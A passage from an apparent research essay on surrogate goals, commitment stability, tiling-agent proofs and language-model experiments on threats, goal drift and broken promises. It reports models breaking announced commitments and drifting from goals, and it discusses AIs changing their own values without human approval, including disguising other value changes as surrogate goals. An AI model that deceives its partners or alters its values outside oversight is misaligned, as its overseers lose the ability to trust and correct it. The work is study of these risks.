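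Now the bandits can come unarmed, and the caravan promises to respond as it would if they were armed. If it gives in, nothing is trampled and each side gets 4. If it resists, it keeps its goods and gets 9, while the bandits go hungry and get −1. In either case, both sides do better than if the bandits had come armed and the caravan had responded the same way.

| Caravan, bandits | Armed ambush | Unarmed ambush |
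|---|---|---|
| The merchant tells the caravan to give in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| The merchant tells the caravan to resist | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

But the merchant chooses the caravan's instructions. The bandits do better unarmed whatever the instructions are, and once they come unarmed, the merchant does better to order resistance. The only equilibrium is therefore the bottom right cell. The caravan has kept its promise, since it would resist armed bandits too. But the bandits' payoff has fallen from 3 to −1, because the merchant has picked a tougher bargainer now that a fight would do little damage.

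Resistance can spread without anyone planning it. If merchants copy whichever instructions have been making more money, it spreads as soon as more than half of the bandits come unarmed. In the same way, a developer could keep a surrogate goal in every version of an agent while repeatedly selecting for agents that give in less. An inspector who looked only for the surrogate goal would find nothing wrong.

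Bandits who foresee this won't disarm. If they can show the merchant in advance that they will come armed, the caravan gives in and the bandits get 3, which is better than −1. Both sides then miss the outcome worth 4 to each. The bandits might instead give up and take to farming, which is a good result, but losing the other party is bad if they were useful, like an investor who would have built a bridge on the route. In Kovarik's version of the investor case, both sides walk away and end up worse off than in the original game.

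Repeated dealings can help hold a commitment in place. Suppose the bandits come unarmed until a caravan resists, then carry weapons for good, and the caravans give in from then on. A merchant who orders resistance gets 9 once and 3 every time after that, compared with a steady 4 for never resisting. Never resisting is better if the chance of another encounter is always at least five in six. This is a clear case of the outside view of commitment, because the caravans cannot hide resistance and the bandits respond to it. But the bandits' response is also a commitment, and they too have a reason to abandon it, because once the caravans are giving in again, the bandits would get 4 by leaving their weapons at home and 3 by carrying them.

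Critics of the objection answer that the merchant in the example made the wrong promise, which was to treat unarmed bandits like armed ones. They say the merchant should have promised to treat them as armed bandits would have been treated if nobody had thought of coming unarmed, and that the bandits should accept nothing less. Kovarik agrees that this stronger promise would solve the problem, but doesn't know how anyone could make it, since a world where nobody had thought of the idea might differ in many other ways. He expects safe Pareto improvements to work in some settings but not others.

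### Changing goals before anything else

Oesterheld accepts that a principal must not adjust its other decisions to take advantage of the arrangement. He says it would be a problem if he planned to give an AI a surrogate goal in 20 years and trained his systems differently in the meantime because of that plan. But he thinks the condition is easier to meet than Kovarik suggests. If an agent modifies itself immediately, the modified goals guide all its later decisions, and there is no separate principal, like the merchant, who could order resistance.

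The running example supports him. A target that judges by U would benefit from conceding to only 20% of surrogate threats instead of 60%. Under U+V, the same change raises the expected loss from 46 to 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 100 = 82. A target that has adopted V therefore doesn't want to exploit the fact that spheres are harmless under U, because it now counts them as a loss.

This reply works only if the goal stays fixed, so it depends on the argument that an agent will protect a goal it has adopted. It also assumes that the agent decides whether its goal changes. A developer who still judges by U and can retrain the agent next month is in the merchant's position.

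The order of decisions matters for another reason. In a post about a gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals, Oesterheld asks why agents would settle on a safe Pareto improvement. It could beat their default strategies without beating every alternative. As DiGiovanni restates the problem, Oesterheld and Conitzer compare the delegates' play in the new game only with their play in the original, and one of the parties might prefer a third game.

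In the running example, if few enough threateners were stubborn, a target that judges by U would do even better by refusing every threat. An agent that compares the surrogate goal with all its options, not just the default, may never adopt it, or may abandon it when it reconsiders.

DiGiovanni describes two ways to close the gap. One is to find a transformation that improves on any programs the agents might have chosen, as the renegotiation programs are meant to do, so that there is no privileged default to compare with. The other is to adopt the surrogate goal first and only then consider other commitments. The agent then already cares about the surrogate threats when it decides how tough to be, which it would not if it set its demands first. DiGiovanni infers that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments.

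### Contracts with secret amendments

Oesterheld also gives an example with people. Two parties each send a lawyer to bargain for them, and both sign a contract to pay the lawyers only according to results in the safer game. The lawyers know their clients don't really care about the harmless outcomes, but they bargain as if those outcomes mattered because their fees depend on them. A client who begs for a tougher line gives them no reason to take one. He admits that the clients could still hire more aggressive lawyers.

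The ban on other payments is essential. Suppose the merchant pays the caravan's driver a tenth of what the caravan would have earned against armed bandits. The driver gets 0.3 for giving in and loses 0.2 for resisting, so the driver gives in. A secret bonus of 0.6 for resisting would make the driver resist and earn the merchant an extra 5. Bandits who suspect such bonuses will ignore the contract, however binding its visible terms are.

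A self-modifying agent both gives and carries out its own instructions, and it can change them without paying anyone. Other parties therefore need to be able to see the changes as well as the original terms.

Renegotiation programs avoid this difficulty by assumption, because the agents submit their programs together and the programs act without being revised. Real agents would have time to change between the inspection and the point when keeping the commitment goes against their interests. An inspection of one version in March therefore doesn't guarantee that the version running in April will keep the commitment.

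The threatener's tolerance for doubt gives a rough idea of how often it would have to inspect. Suppose the target has a 0.1% chance each day of dropping its policy unnoticed. If the surrogate threat costs the threatener 1.9, it stops being attractive about six days after the last inspection; if it costs 1, this takes about two months. The target could also commit not to change for a fixed period, but the threatener would have to verify that commitment too, and would expect trouble on the day it expired.

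Some commitments may be easier to inspect than others. With renegotiation programs, each side has to know how the other's commitment would have responded to different commitments. DiGiovanni asks whether an agent could avoid this by giving a successor a surrogate goal and delegating to it completely, so that counterparts would only have to verify the change of goal. Counterparts would still be inspecting only one successor, and they would need further assurance about what that successor might build.

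DiGiovanni also asks what happens when agents commit one after the other. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument for taking part doesn't depend on simultaneous commitment, but nobody has yet checked this precisely. An agent that moves first might influence the others by announcing its commitment. DiGiovanni and colleagues point out that it might also give away private information, since its willingness to renegotiate could signal how much it fears a conflict.

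### Rules against changing values

The simplest way for a developer to hold a commitment in place is to forbid the agent from changing its values. DiGiovanni warns that such a rule could keep the agent from adopting a useful surrogate goal. Suppose developers who have never thought about surrogate goals strictly prohibit their AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, nobody could give approval, and the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal to make later conflicts less terrible.

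DiGiovanni suggests an exception for cases where the change is a surrogate goal and the AI can't consult any humans, and thinks this would add minimal risk of misalignment. The risk depends on how narrowly the developers can define a surrogate goal, because nobody would be there to check how the AI interpreted the exception. The definition would have to require at least that the new goal leave the AI's other priorities unchanged and concern something that hardly ever happens except as a threat. Otherwise an AI that wanted different values for some other reason could describe them as a surrogate goal.

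According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026*, the center's researchers have begun to evaluate whether current models are willing to make commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements, but very limited capacity is holding back the work.

Once the agent has a surrogate goal, the same rule protects V, and the humans who give or withhold approval become the outside party that keeps the commitment in place. But they judge by U, so once a surrogate threat arrives, they have the same motive to delete V as the original agent had. A threatener that expects them to approve the deletion will threaten U instead.

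The overseers would do better to bind themselves to a notice period, so that any approved deletion takes effect only some weeks after they announce it. A threatener could then make a surrogate threat with a deadline inside that period, knowing that V would still be in place when it came. The overseers could still correct a surrogate goal that had gone wrong, though not quickly. The threatener would also have to believe that they wouldn't shorten the period under pressure.

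## What proofs about trust between an agent and its successor establish

An inspector who approves one version of an agent still has to worry about what that version will build, and so does the agent. All the views so far depend on the agent being able to foresee its successor's choices, for example that a successor without V will refuse to pay to prevent a sphere. This is reasonable for one simple threat, but much less so for years of bargaining by a successor that reasons better than the agent does.

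*Embedded Agency* treats the relationship between an agent and its successor as an odd case of hiring someone to act for you. The employer designs the employee from scratch, but the employee is far more intelligent. The successor could cause trouble without being malicious. If the agent could work out every decision in advance, it could make those decisions itself and would have little need for a successor. Similarly, a programmer can't list in advance the moves of a chess program that plays better than she does, although she may have good reason to expect it to win.

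Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff therefore require a proof of trust to work even when the agent can't predict what its successor will do. They call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The agent has to base its trust on general facts about how the successor chooses.

### An agent that acts only on proof

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied the problem in 2013 for agents that reason in formal logic. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the announcement of their paper, describes "tiling" agents as ones that will approve building very similar agents with similar goals, so that the design repeats.

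Suppose an agent acts only when it has a proof, in some formal system T, that the act will achieve its goal G. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T, but finds proofs much faster. To approve this successor, the agent has to reason as follows:

1. The successor will take an act only if it finds a proof in T that the act achieves G.
2. The agent can't tell in advance which act that will be.
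3. So the agent needs T to prove, for every possible act, that if T proves the act achieves G, then it does achieve G.

Step 3 requires T to vouch for its own proofs, and Löb's theorem prevents this. Let □φ mean "T proves φ". The theorem holds for any T that includes basic arithmetic:

If T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ.

So T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only if it can already prove φ. If T could prove such a statement for every claim that an act achieves G, it would prove that every act achieves G, including acts that it can also prove don't. T would then be inconsistent, and its proofs would be worthless. If T is consistent, the agent can approve only a successor whose acts it has already checked, and it can't check every act in advance when the successor reasons better than it does.

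The theorem's proof uses a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then φ". If T proved L, it would also prove that it proves L, and from these two results it would prove φ. T can formalize this argument, so it proves □L → □φ. By assumption, T also proves □φ → φ, so it proves □L → φ. That is what L means, so T proves L and therefore proves φ.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the problem to three rules that this proof uses. First, if T proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable. Second, if T proves that a statement and an implication from it are both provable, it proves that the conclusion is provable. Third, T proves that every provable statement is provably provable. The standard logics of knowledge and belief include these rules and underlie most models of agents in game theory and computer science. The paper shows that these logics become inconsistent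 once they allow sentences like L, and it offers two logics that avoid the inconsistency. Any such logic has to weaken some part of the derivation, so agents that use it can presumably conclude less about their own reasoning.

But T can show that everything a weaker system proves is true. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent using T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. After ten rewrites the agent is left with T₀ and can't approve another successor in this way. If its partners rely on these proofs to trust its promise not to threaten them, they know in advance that the proofs will cover only ten rewrites.

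### Ways round the obstacle

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two constructions that each produce an endless chain of agents, in which every agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. The paper calls these constructions clever but "nonstandard" in flavour, and suggests letting the successor think but not act. The original agent then only has to judge each act the successor recommends. If the successor supplies a proof, the agent can check it line by line without assuming that all proofs in T are sound. However, the agent can't rewrite the part of itself that checks proofs and acts, so that part could become a bottleneck for a much faster successor.

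Another approach keeps the successor free to act but changes what the agent has to prove. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) illustrates this with a program that must decide either whether to accept chocolate, which it should, or whether to make another program its successor. Every later program in the chain should also accept chocolate. For a bargaining agent, accepting chocolate could stand for passing up a chance to threaten a partner.

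The obvious design accepts a successor if T proves that the successor is "good", meaning that it takes the chocolate and so does every program in any chain of successors it could start. But this design can't approve itself, because T would have to prove that every program it proves good really is good. Consider a program that refuses chocolate. T can prove that this program isn't good, so T would have to prove that it never proves the program good. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if T is inconsistent.

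The remedy is to call a program good if it takes the chocolate and every successor it accepts is *provably* good in the same sense. The program accepts only successors with such a proof, so it meets the definition trivially and can accept itself. It can prove that a proof will exist for each new successor, but not that the conclusions of these proofs will be true. A designer who trusts T can therefore conclude that all the successors will take the chocolate, but the program can't. The remedy is also brittle, because the program rejects a successor that searches for a proof that a proof exists, although such a successor looks just as safe.

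*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* gives a simpler rule, which it credits to Wei Dai. The program accepts a successor only if it can prove that the successor always takes the chocolate and accepts no successor that the program itself would reject. The program passes its own test, because it can't accept a successor that it would reject. But the range of acceptable successors can never grow from one version to the next, so the program would have to reject a successor that had learned to recognise safe designs the program itself couldn't.

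### Trust based on expected results

An agent that weighs probabilities only has to expect its successor's choices to turn out well enough on average, so it doesn't need a guarantee about every act. According to Demski, Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski says in the comments on *Seeking Collaborators*, his call for help with the tiling problem, that he has lost interest in the proof-based approach, partly because he finds maximising expected value a better way to think about agents.

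An agent that reasons with probabilities also faces a self-reference problem, because it needs beliefs about a system that contains those beliefs. Jessica Taylor, Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein represented such beliefs using reflective oracles, imaginary devices that give a computation access to the result of any computation, including its own. Demski observes that trusting a successor is easy if you can foresee everything it will do, so results that rely on these oracles do not address the hard part of the problem.

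Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2016, is closer to what a real agent could do. It treats the agent's degrees of belief as market prices and requires that no simple betting strategy can exploit them indefinitely. Such an agent comes to trust its later self. If it learns that its later self will give a claim a probability of 70%, its own probability for that claim approaches 70%. This is guaranteed only in the long run, however, and the agent can make any finite number of mistakes first.

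Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport published tiling theorems for updateless agents in 2025. Their simplest result concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, using the beliefs it held before observing anything. Any policy that involves self-modification has a counterpart that behaves the same way without it. If the two always score equally, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

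The theorem needs this equality, which they call a fairness assumption, because an environment could otherwise punish an agent simply for staying as it is. Bargaining can easily violate it. Suppose a threatener makes the surrogate threat only if it finds a real aversion to spheres in the target's code. An updateless target that would concede to sphere threats just as often, but doesn't mind spheres, gets the default threat and expects to lose 46. It can reduce this to 6 by writing V into its goals, so it does prefer to modify itself. The theorem covers threateners that care only about how the target will behave. (Partners who insist on a particular kind of code, as they might when they inspect each other, aren't covered.)

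This first theorem also involves hardly any trust, because a single calculation settles everything the agent will ever do. A more realistic updateless agent still uses its early beliefs, but chooses one act at a time without knowing what it will choose elsewhere. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. In Demski's example, it chooses between a red and a green button on two occasions. It gets $10 if it chooses green both times, $5 if it chooses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the chance that it will choose green on the other occasion is less than one third, it expects to get more by choosing red.

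Refusing threats can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the target could receive a default threat in ten situations it can tell apart, and the threatener considers only how many of the ten would end in a concession. In the running example, threats stop being worthwhile once the target would concede in at most one of the ten. But if the target expects to concede in the other nine, refusing in this one doesn't deter the threatener, and the target loses 100 instead of 10. So it concedes in all ten, though it would lose nothing by refusing in all ten, and it would gladly rewrite itself to fix this.

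The main theorem assumes that there are no such traps and that each modification changes the agent's response to just one other observation. Its proof compares a modification that would force a particular later act with leaving the choice to the agent's later judgement. By a finer version of the fairness assumption, forcing the act is worth the same as already being disposed to take it, which can't be worth more than the best act the agent could name in advance. The agent expects its later judgement to do at least as well as that best act, so it never strictly prefers to force its later choice.

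The agent reaches this conclusion without knowing what it will later do, as the Vingean principle requires. But it must either know how good its later choice will be or overestimate it. Demski and his co-authors compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you know the move, and admit that the assumption almost violates the principle. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an undated proof on a personal website, claims to weaken the assumption by letting the agent underrate its later choice by an amount that shrinks to zero on average as it learns. Demski has been working on a theorem in which instances of an updateless agent communicate, according to notes he posted as abramdemski (2025).

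### The beliefs an updateless agent starts from

Logical induction makes one problem with updatelessness worse. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it hasn't had time to think, and an updateless agent would use those beliefs to choose its policy. The agent could then commit before it has thought enough, as agents do in a commitment race, even with no rival to hurry it.

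Demski and his co-authors want the agent to act as if it had learned from later evidence whenever that is to its advantage. To show when it is, they describe a predictor that flips a coin of unknown bias after you have seen some practice flips. On heads, the predictor asks you for $10. On tails, it pays you $100 if you would have paid on heads. If the predictor considers what you would do after seeing those particular practice flips, you should use them to estimate the chance of heads, and agree to pay if it is below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over all the practice flips you might have seen, you should ignore the ones you saw and pay.

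A bargaining target can reason similarly. Suppose it learns that threateners lose less by carrying out threats than it had thought, so it must concede less often to deter them. If threateners predict how it will respond to this news, it should lower its concession rate. If they committed earlier based on its average behaviour, changing its response to this news affects them only by changing that average. So an updateless target can sometimes learn without weakening its commitment, but it has to know which information its opponents are using.

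Nobody has yet extended this to an agent that is unsure of the results of its own calculations. In *coherent care*, from February 2026, Demski was still looking for his next tiling theorem. He argues that updateless decision theory is best for a wide class of problems, but only if the agent supplies suitable starting beliefs. He considers this requirement, which causal decision theory doesn't have, a real drawback.

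### When the design survives and the commitment doesn't

A tiling theorem guarantees that successors keep the criterion an agent uses to approve them, but not that they keep every policy the agent adopts under that criterion, as two steps of the running example show.

Suppose the target approves whichever successor has the lowest expected loss as measured by U, given what it now knows. Before any threat is made, the target works out that threateners will read its code and, if it takes spheres seriously, will make the surrogate threat. That switch would reduce its expected loss from 46 to 6, so it builds a successor that will concede to sphere threats as though it had V.

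A threatener then threatens to create a sphere. The successor still judges changes by U, and it compares two possible successors of its own that differ only in how they respond to this threat. One hands over the resource and loses 10. The other refuses and loses nothing, because spheres do no harm by U. The successor can easily prove that refusing is better by U, so it approves the one that refuses. The design has tiled, since every version uses the same criterion, but the newest version no longer keeps the commitment.

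Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle here, because the agent can foresee the only choice on which the two successors differ. The theorem stops an agent from vouching in general for choices it can't foresee. That might make an agent that acts only on proof reluctant to redesign itself completely, but it doesn't prevent a small edit that removes one disadvantageous policy.

Other criteria can give the opposite result.

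| Criterion for approving a successor | Loss if it keeps the commitment | Loss if it drops the commitment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, judged after the surrogate threat | 10 | 0 | Drops it |
| U+V, judged after the surrogate threat | 10 | 100 | Keeps it |
| U, judged by policy from beliefs held before any threat | 6 | 46 | Keeps it |

Like the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, the second row assumes that the threatener won't react to the loss of V. The third row assumes that threateners can read the agent's policy, including any plan to drop the commitment later.

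*pitfalls of building udt agents* gives the usual argument for the third criterion, which is that if an agent built some other way would choose to become updateless, its designers should have made it updateless from the start. But if the target had started out believing that threateners never read code, it would have planned to ignore sphere threats, and tiling would have preserved that plan too.

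Designers could also make the commitment part of the criterion, as in the chocolate example. An agent that approves only successors that will never make threats can't give up this requirement for the 5.2 it could gain by threatening a partner. This protects a bargaining commitment more directly than maximising expected value does, but it brings back the Löbian obstacle. Demski still hopes to prove that safety properties of a whole system tile, without proving that each act is safe.

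### Opponents, errors and learned systems

Two agents can both tile and still ruin each other. For example, updateless agents that clash over incompatible firm demands do not want to change their decision procedures when they judge those procedures by their starting beliefs. *Seeking Collaborators* leaves conflict between powerful AIs with different values to a later stage of Demski's programme. He notes there that where game theory allows cooperation, it often allows almost any other outcome, including ones where nobody gets what they want.

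Löb's theorem can help opponents cooperate. Suppose each of two programs cooperates if it can prove that the other will. They can prove that if their mutual cooperation is provable, it will happen. By Löb's theorem, they can then prove that it will happen, so both cooperate. Demski expects this sort of reasoning to matter for cooperation between agents. But it applies only to the programs that each side has read, so an agent that could later rewrite itself would also have to prove something about its successors.

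A guarantee that errors become rarer on average may also protect an agent poorly against an opponent. Suppose an agent misjudges its later self only at decisions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. It makes 100 errors in its first 10,000 decisions, or 1%, and the rate keeps falling towards zero, but the errors never stop. An opponent that could recognise these moments would make its threats then, and the agent might lose its commitment at the first one.

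It is hard to say what the theorems would apply to in systems built by machine learning, because they start from a known rule for choosing and nobody writes such a rule into a neural network. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* suggests looking for guarantees about what learning systems of unknown design converge to. Demski replies that interesting systems would take too long to converge, and that nobody knows how to rule out that such a system contains agents with their own views on self-improvement. *Abram Demski*, his MATS profile page for prospective trainees, describes the open question as when one learning process with limited reasoning should come to trust another. We can't yet tell whether a trained system judges by U, by U+V or by something like its earlier beliefs, so we don't know which row of the table applies to it.

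## What experiments on language models show

Researchers can at least observe how a trained system responds to threats. In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues published what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals. They tried to make language models respond to a harmless threat exactly as they would to a harmful one.

### Burning money instead of doing harm

The surrogate in these experiments is burnt money. In the advertising example, the rival could threaten to burn her $100 instead of spending it on advertisements.

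The researchers had GPT-4 write 101 threat scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one scenario, a restaurant owner has refused to pay for a listing in a fraudulent business directory. In the default version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about him, at a stated cost to itself. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also has a pointless version, in which the threat is to do something like spend the money on baking pineapple pizzas. The model can only give in or refuse.

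In early trials, some models seemed never to give in to threats. This makes a surrogate goal trivial to implement, because a model that refuses every threat treats threats against its real goal and its surrogate goal alike. In other trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to harmful ones. The researchers suspect that threats in the training text are rarely as pointless as they look. They added instructions to correct both tendencies, so the concession rates partly reflect the prompt and don't show how the models would bargain on their own.

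The models, which include GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are several generations old.

The simplest method was a prompt that explained surrogate goals, told the model to adopt one and gave examples of how to recognise a surrogate threat. Fine-tuning changes the model itself through further training on chosen examples. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, using 69 scenarios for training and the other 32 for testing. In one variant, they recorded the model's answers to each default threat and trained it to give the same answers to the surrogate threat. This worked better than training it on answers from GPT-4, although GPT-4 was more capable.

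The remaining method divides the task into three steps:

1. The model decides whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat.
2. If it does, the model rewrites it as the default threat that the threatener would otherwise have made.
3. The model responds to the rewritten scenario in its usual way.

Each step has a separate context, so the model that responds sees only the rewritten scenario. Another version of the experiment used GPT-3.5 fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

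### How closely the responses matched

Let p₀ be the probability that the unmodified model gives in to the default threat in some scenario, and pₛ the probability that the modified model gives in to the surrogate threat. The main measure of success is the average across scenarios of

(pₛ − p₀)².

The researchers estimated each probability from 20 answers. With so few answers, the two estimates would usually differ even if the model treated both threats identically. At a true concession rate of 60%, chance alone would add an average of 0.024 to the squared difference. Oesterheld and colleagues correct for this noise, and the corrected estimate is sometimes negative. A true squared difference of 0.001 would correspond to a difference of about 3 percentage points.

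They also wrote 1,216 scenarios to check for changes in behaviour where no one was making a threat, surrogate or otherwise. In these, the model could prevent money from burning, for example when a bush fire was approaching a house full of cash.

| Method | Match between surrogate and default threats | Change in the non-threat scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Much the worst | A little over 5%, or over 10% without written reasoning |
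| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to default threats almost unchanged, didn't make models more likely to give in to pointless threats, and had little or no effect on tests of general ability. Prompting was less reliable. Claude 3 Opus did much worse on some ability tests with the prompt, mostly because it refused to answer more often, while GPT-4 did about as well as before. With GPT-3.5, the three-step method produced usable responses for only 55 of the 101 scenarios because the model often refused to rewrite the threats.

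A threatener's choice of threat depends on the direction of an error as well as its size. Suppose the target in the running example gives in to 60% of default threats, and the threatener loses 2 by carrying out either kind of threat. If the target gives in to 63% of surrogate threats, the threatener expects 5.56 instead of 5.2, and the target's expected loss by U rises only from 6 to 6.3. If the target gives in to 57%, the threatener expects only 4.84 from a surrogate threat, so it returns to the default threat, and the target's expected loss is 46. The squared difference counts these errors equally, but developers should much prefer a target that gives in too often to surrogate threats to one that gives in too rarely.

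In the non-threat scenarios, the researchers treat any extra effort to stop money burning as a side effect, which makes sense for a user who doesn't want an assistant campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. But this raises a difficulty they don't discuss, because the argument that an adopted goal protects itself applies only to an agent that objects to the surrogate event for its own sake. A model that responds to burning money only when someone threatens to do it seems to have a policy of conceding to threats, not a new goal. The three-step method, which has the fewest side effects, may therefore give the agent the least reason to keep the commitment. The larger change in the fine-tuned models could reflect a real aversion, but it could also come from the prompt, which the researchers gave to those models as well.

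### Keeping the model from knowing

Oesterheld and colleagues split the three steps across separate contexts instead of asking for them in one long piece of reasoning, partly because an explanation of surrogate goals might make the model answer more like a game theory text. They also worried that a model might be less inclined to give in if it knew the threat was only a surrogate, because it would know the user would not really be harmed.

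The target in the running example faces this temptation after a surrogate threat, when conceding loses 10 by U and refusing loses nothing. The three-step method avoids it by hiding the relevant fact from the model that decides whether to give in. That model believes the company will spread rumours, so it judges by U and still concedes at the usual rate. Parfit's imaginary hypnotists similarly gave people a useful belief and made them forget the treatment.

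If the worry is justified, the commitment would not be stable under reflection. A self-modifying agent could inspect all three steps, see that nobody was threatening the user's business, and remove the rewriting step. An agent without that access would keep the commitment only because it couldn't remove that step.

The experiment doesn't establish that the worry is justified, though. Prompting, which puts the explanation and the decision in the same context, matched the default responses much less well, but the reported measure doesn't distinguish giving in too rarely from giving in too often. Prompting also changed the models' responses to default threats, so the models may simply have been confused.

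The results for fine-tuned models are somewhat more encouraging, because these models interpret the surrogate threat correctly and still give in at about the right rate. However, in two of the three main variants, the training answers contain no reasoning about surrogate goals. A model can learn to give such answers without working out why the user should pay to stop a stranger from burning his own money. Oesterheld and colleagues never gave a model the chance to reconsider the surrogate goal and remove it.

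### Evaluations of rash commitments

An agent can also do damage by committing too readily. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether models make commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements, including when a user asks for them. It also plans to look for models that commit without investigating before a high-stakes decision, even though they have the time and tools to investigate. Other tests cover misunderstandings of safe Pareto improvements and overconfidence about questions on which experts disagree.

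The plan is to start with conversations, then move to negotiations in which models delegate to other models, and finally to simulated worlds. In its 2026 summer update, the Center on Long-Term Risk mentions a brief report on the initial work but gives no failure rates. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, describes a workflow for the evaluations and outlines what should count as an unambiguous failure.

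The center expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and it isn't sure how well evidence from current models will apply to later ones. From informal impressions, its researchers think current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material.

These evaluations cover the moment when an agent makes a commitment. A model that recommends an irrevocable demand for 60% might abandon it as soon as it faced a competing demand, or might keep it and end up in a conflict. A small extension could distinguish the two. After the model commits, the evaluator would reveal that the other side has also locked in a demand for 60%, and offer the model a way to withdraw its own.

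### Reconsidering a plan or a preference

In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) studied reflection more directly, in early experiments with GPT-3.5 and several versions of GPT-4. They wanted to know whether problems of reflective stability would appear in language models before the models could do useful research on AI safety.

Lucassen and colleagues describe an agent's plans as a stack, with its broadest aims at the top and its immediate task at the bottom. An agent that works on long projects has to abandon plans that aren't working. They propose that a capable agent will reconsider an item on the stack when planning again from that point, with everything it now knows, would change what it does next. If the agent would, on reflection, give up one of its highest aims, this useful habit will eventually lead it to do so.

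The rule is awkward for surrogate goals because the agent would reconsider its commitment just when a threatener was relying on it. Until someone threatens to make a sphere, planning again without V would hardly change what the agent does, so it has no reason to reconsider V. Once the threat arrives, V determines whether the agent hands over a resource worth 10.

One experiment tested whether models reconsider in this way. The researchers told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to solve quadratic equations by factoring, and to switch to the quadratic formula only if necessary. They interrupted each solution at intervals to ask whether a different approach would be better. GPT-4 became markedly more likely to recommend a change shortly before the point where it had switched methods, while GPT-3.5 showed no such pattern. In a separate test, models had to learn which of three slot-machine arms paid best, and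 more capable models were not obviously better at switching.

The experiment on preferences is closer to self-modification. The researchers asked each model to choose between pairs of cards from the game Dominion and looked for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. They then asked whether the model wanted to remove a cycle. GPT-4 had fewer cycles than GPT-3.5 and always chose to remove them, in all six versions of the question. Some versions asked about keeping the cycle and others about removing it, so a habit of saying yes can't explain the result.

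Lucassen and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable models may be more likely to abandon unstable preferences when they examine them, but they call their results very preliminary. The models only said what they wanted, and their answers didn't change any of their preferences. A preference for consistency also wouldn't determine whether an agent keeps V, since U and U+V are both consistent.

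### Goals that drift

More recent experiments have tested whether agents lose their goals without deciding to. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), researchers gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing goals, sometimes over more than 100,000 tokens. All the agents tended to drift further from their instructions in long tasks that required them to adapt under adversarial pressure, though some drifted much more than others.

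*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that most state-of-the-art models now resist that kind of pressure. In a simulated stock market, recent models generally stuck to the goal of maximising a hedge fund's profits. But when they started with the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, they often continued in the same direction.

A successor that takes over a negotiation could fail in the same way. Its instructions might forbid threats, while the record it inherits contains several that its predecessor made under pressure. The successor may follow the record instead of the instructions, so an inspector who read only the instructions would wrongly conclude that it still refused to make threats.

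Drift could also make a commitment firmer. *Inherited Goal Drift* warns that agents may mistake an instrumental goal for their main one. An agent that at first minded spheres only as a tactic might come to mind them for their own sake. Neither study tested bargaining commitments, and neither can show what an agent would do if it noticed the drift and could choose which goal to keep.

### Broken promises

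Several studies from 2026 test whether models do what they tell others they will do. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, had nine models play six simple games. Each model was told what it had supposedly announced and what the other players had announced, and then chose privately. Averaged across models and games, the choice differed from the announcement in 56.6% of cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 29.4% for a small Qwen model to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

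The models broke promises in 72.9% of the cases where they could benefit from doing so without harming the group, compared with 38.4% of the cases where they could benefit at the group's expense. In most cases where they broke a promise, their written reasoning showed little sign that they had noticed.

These figures probably overstate how readily models would abandon a commitment of their own. The researchers had assigned the promises, and the prompt told each model to maximise its payout, so a model would have had to disobey its instructions to keep a promise that reduced its payout.

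In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the models make their own announcements. In each of ten rounds, five players wrote private plans, announced their intended actions in turn, and then acted. They could see what everyone had done. The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick.

How often the models broke their announcements depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in a game where the reward depends on the lowest effort any player makes, but it broke 61.9% in a game where everyone loses unless someone volunteers. In a game about whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only when less than half full, Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.6% of its announcements.

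Players who often broke their announcements weren't always exploiting the others. In a game where five diners split the bill equally, each gets a payoff of 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. Groups of Llama players usually announced that they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, earning an average of 2.99. GPT-5.2 players broke their word almost as often, but they all ordered the expensive dish and earned 2.

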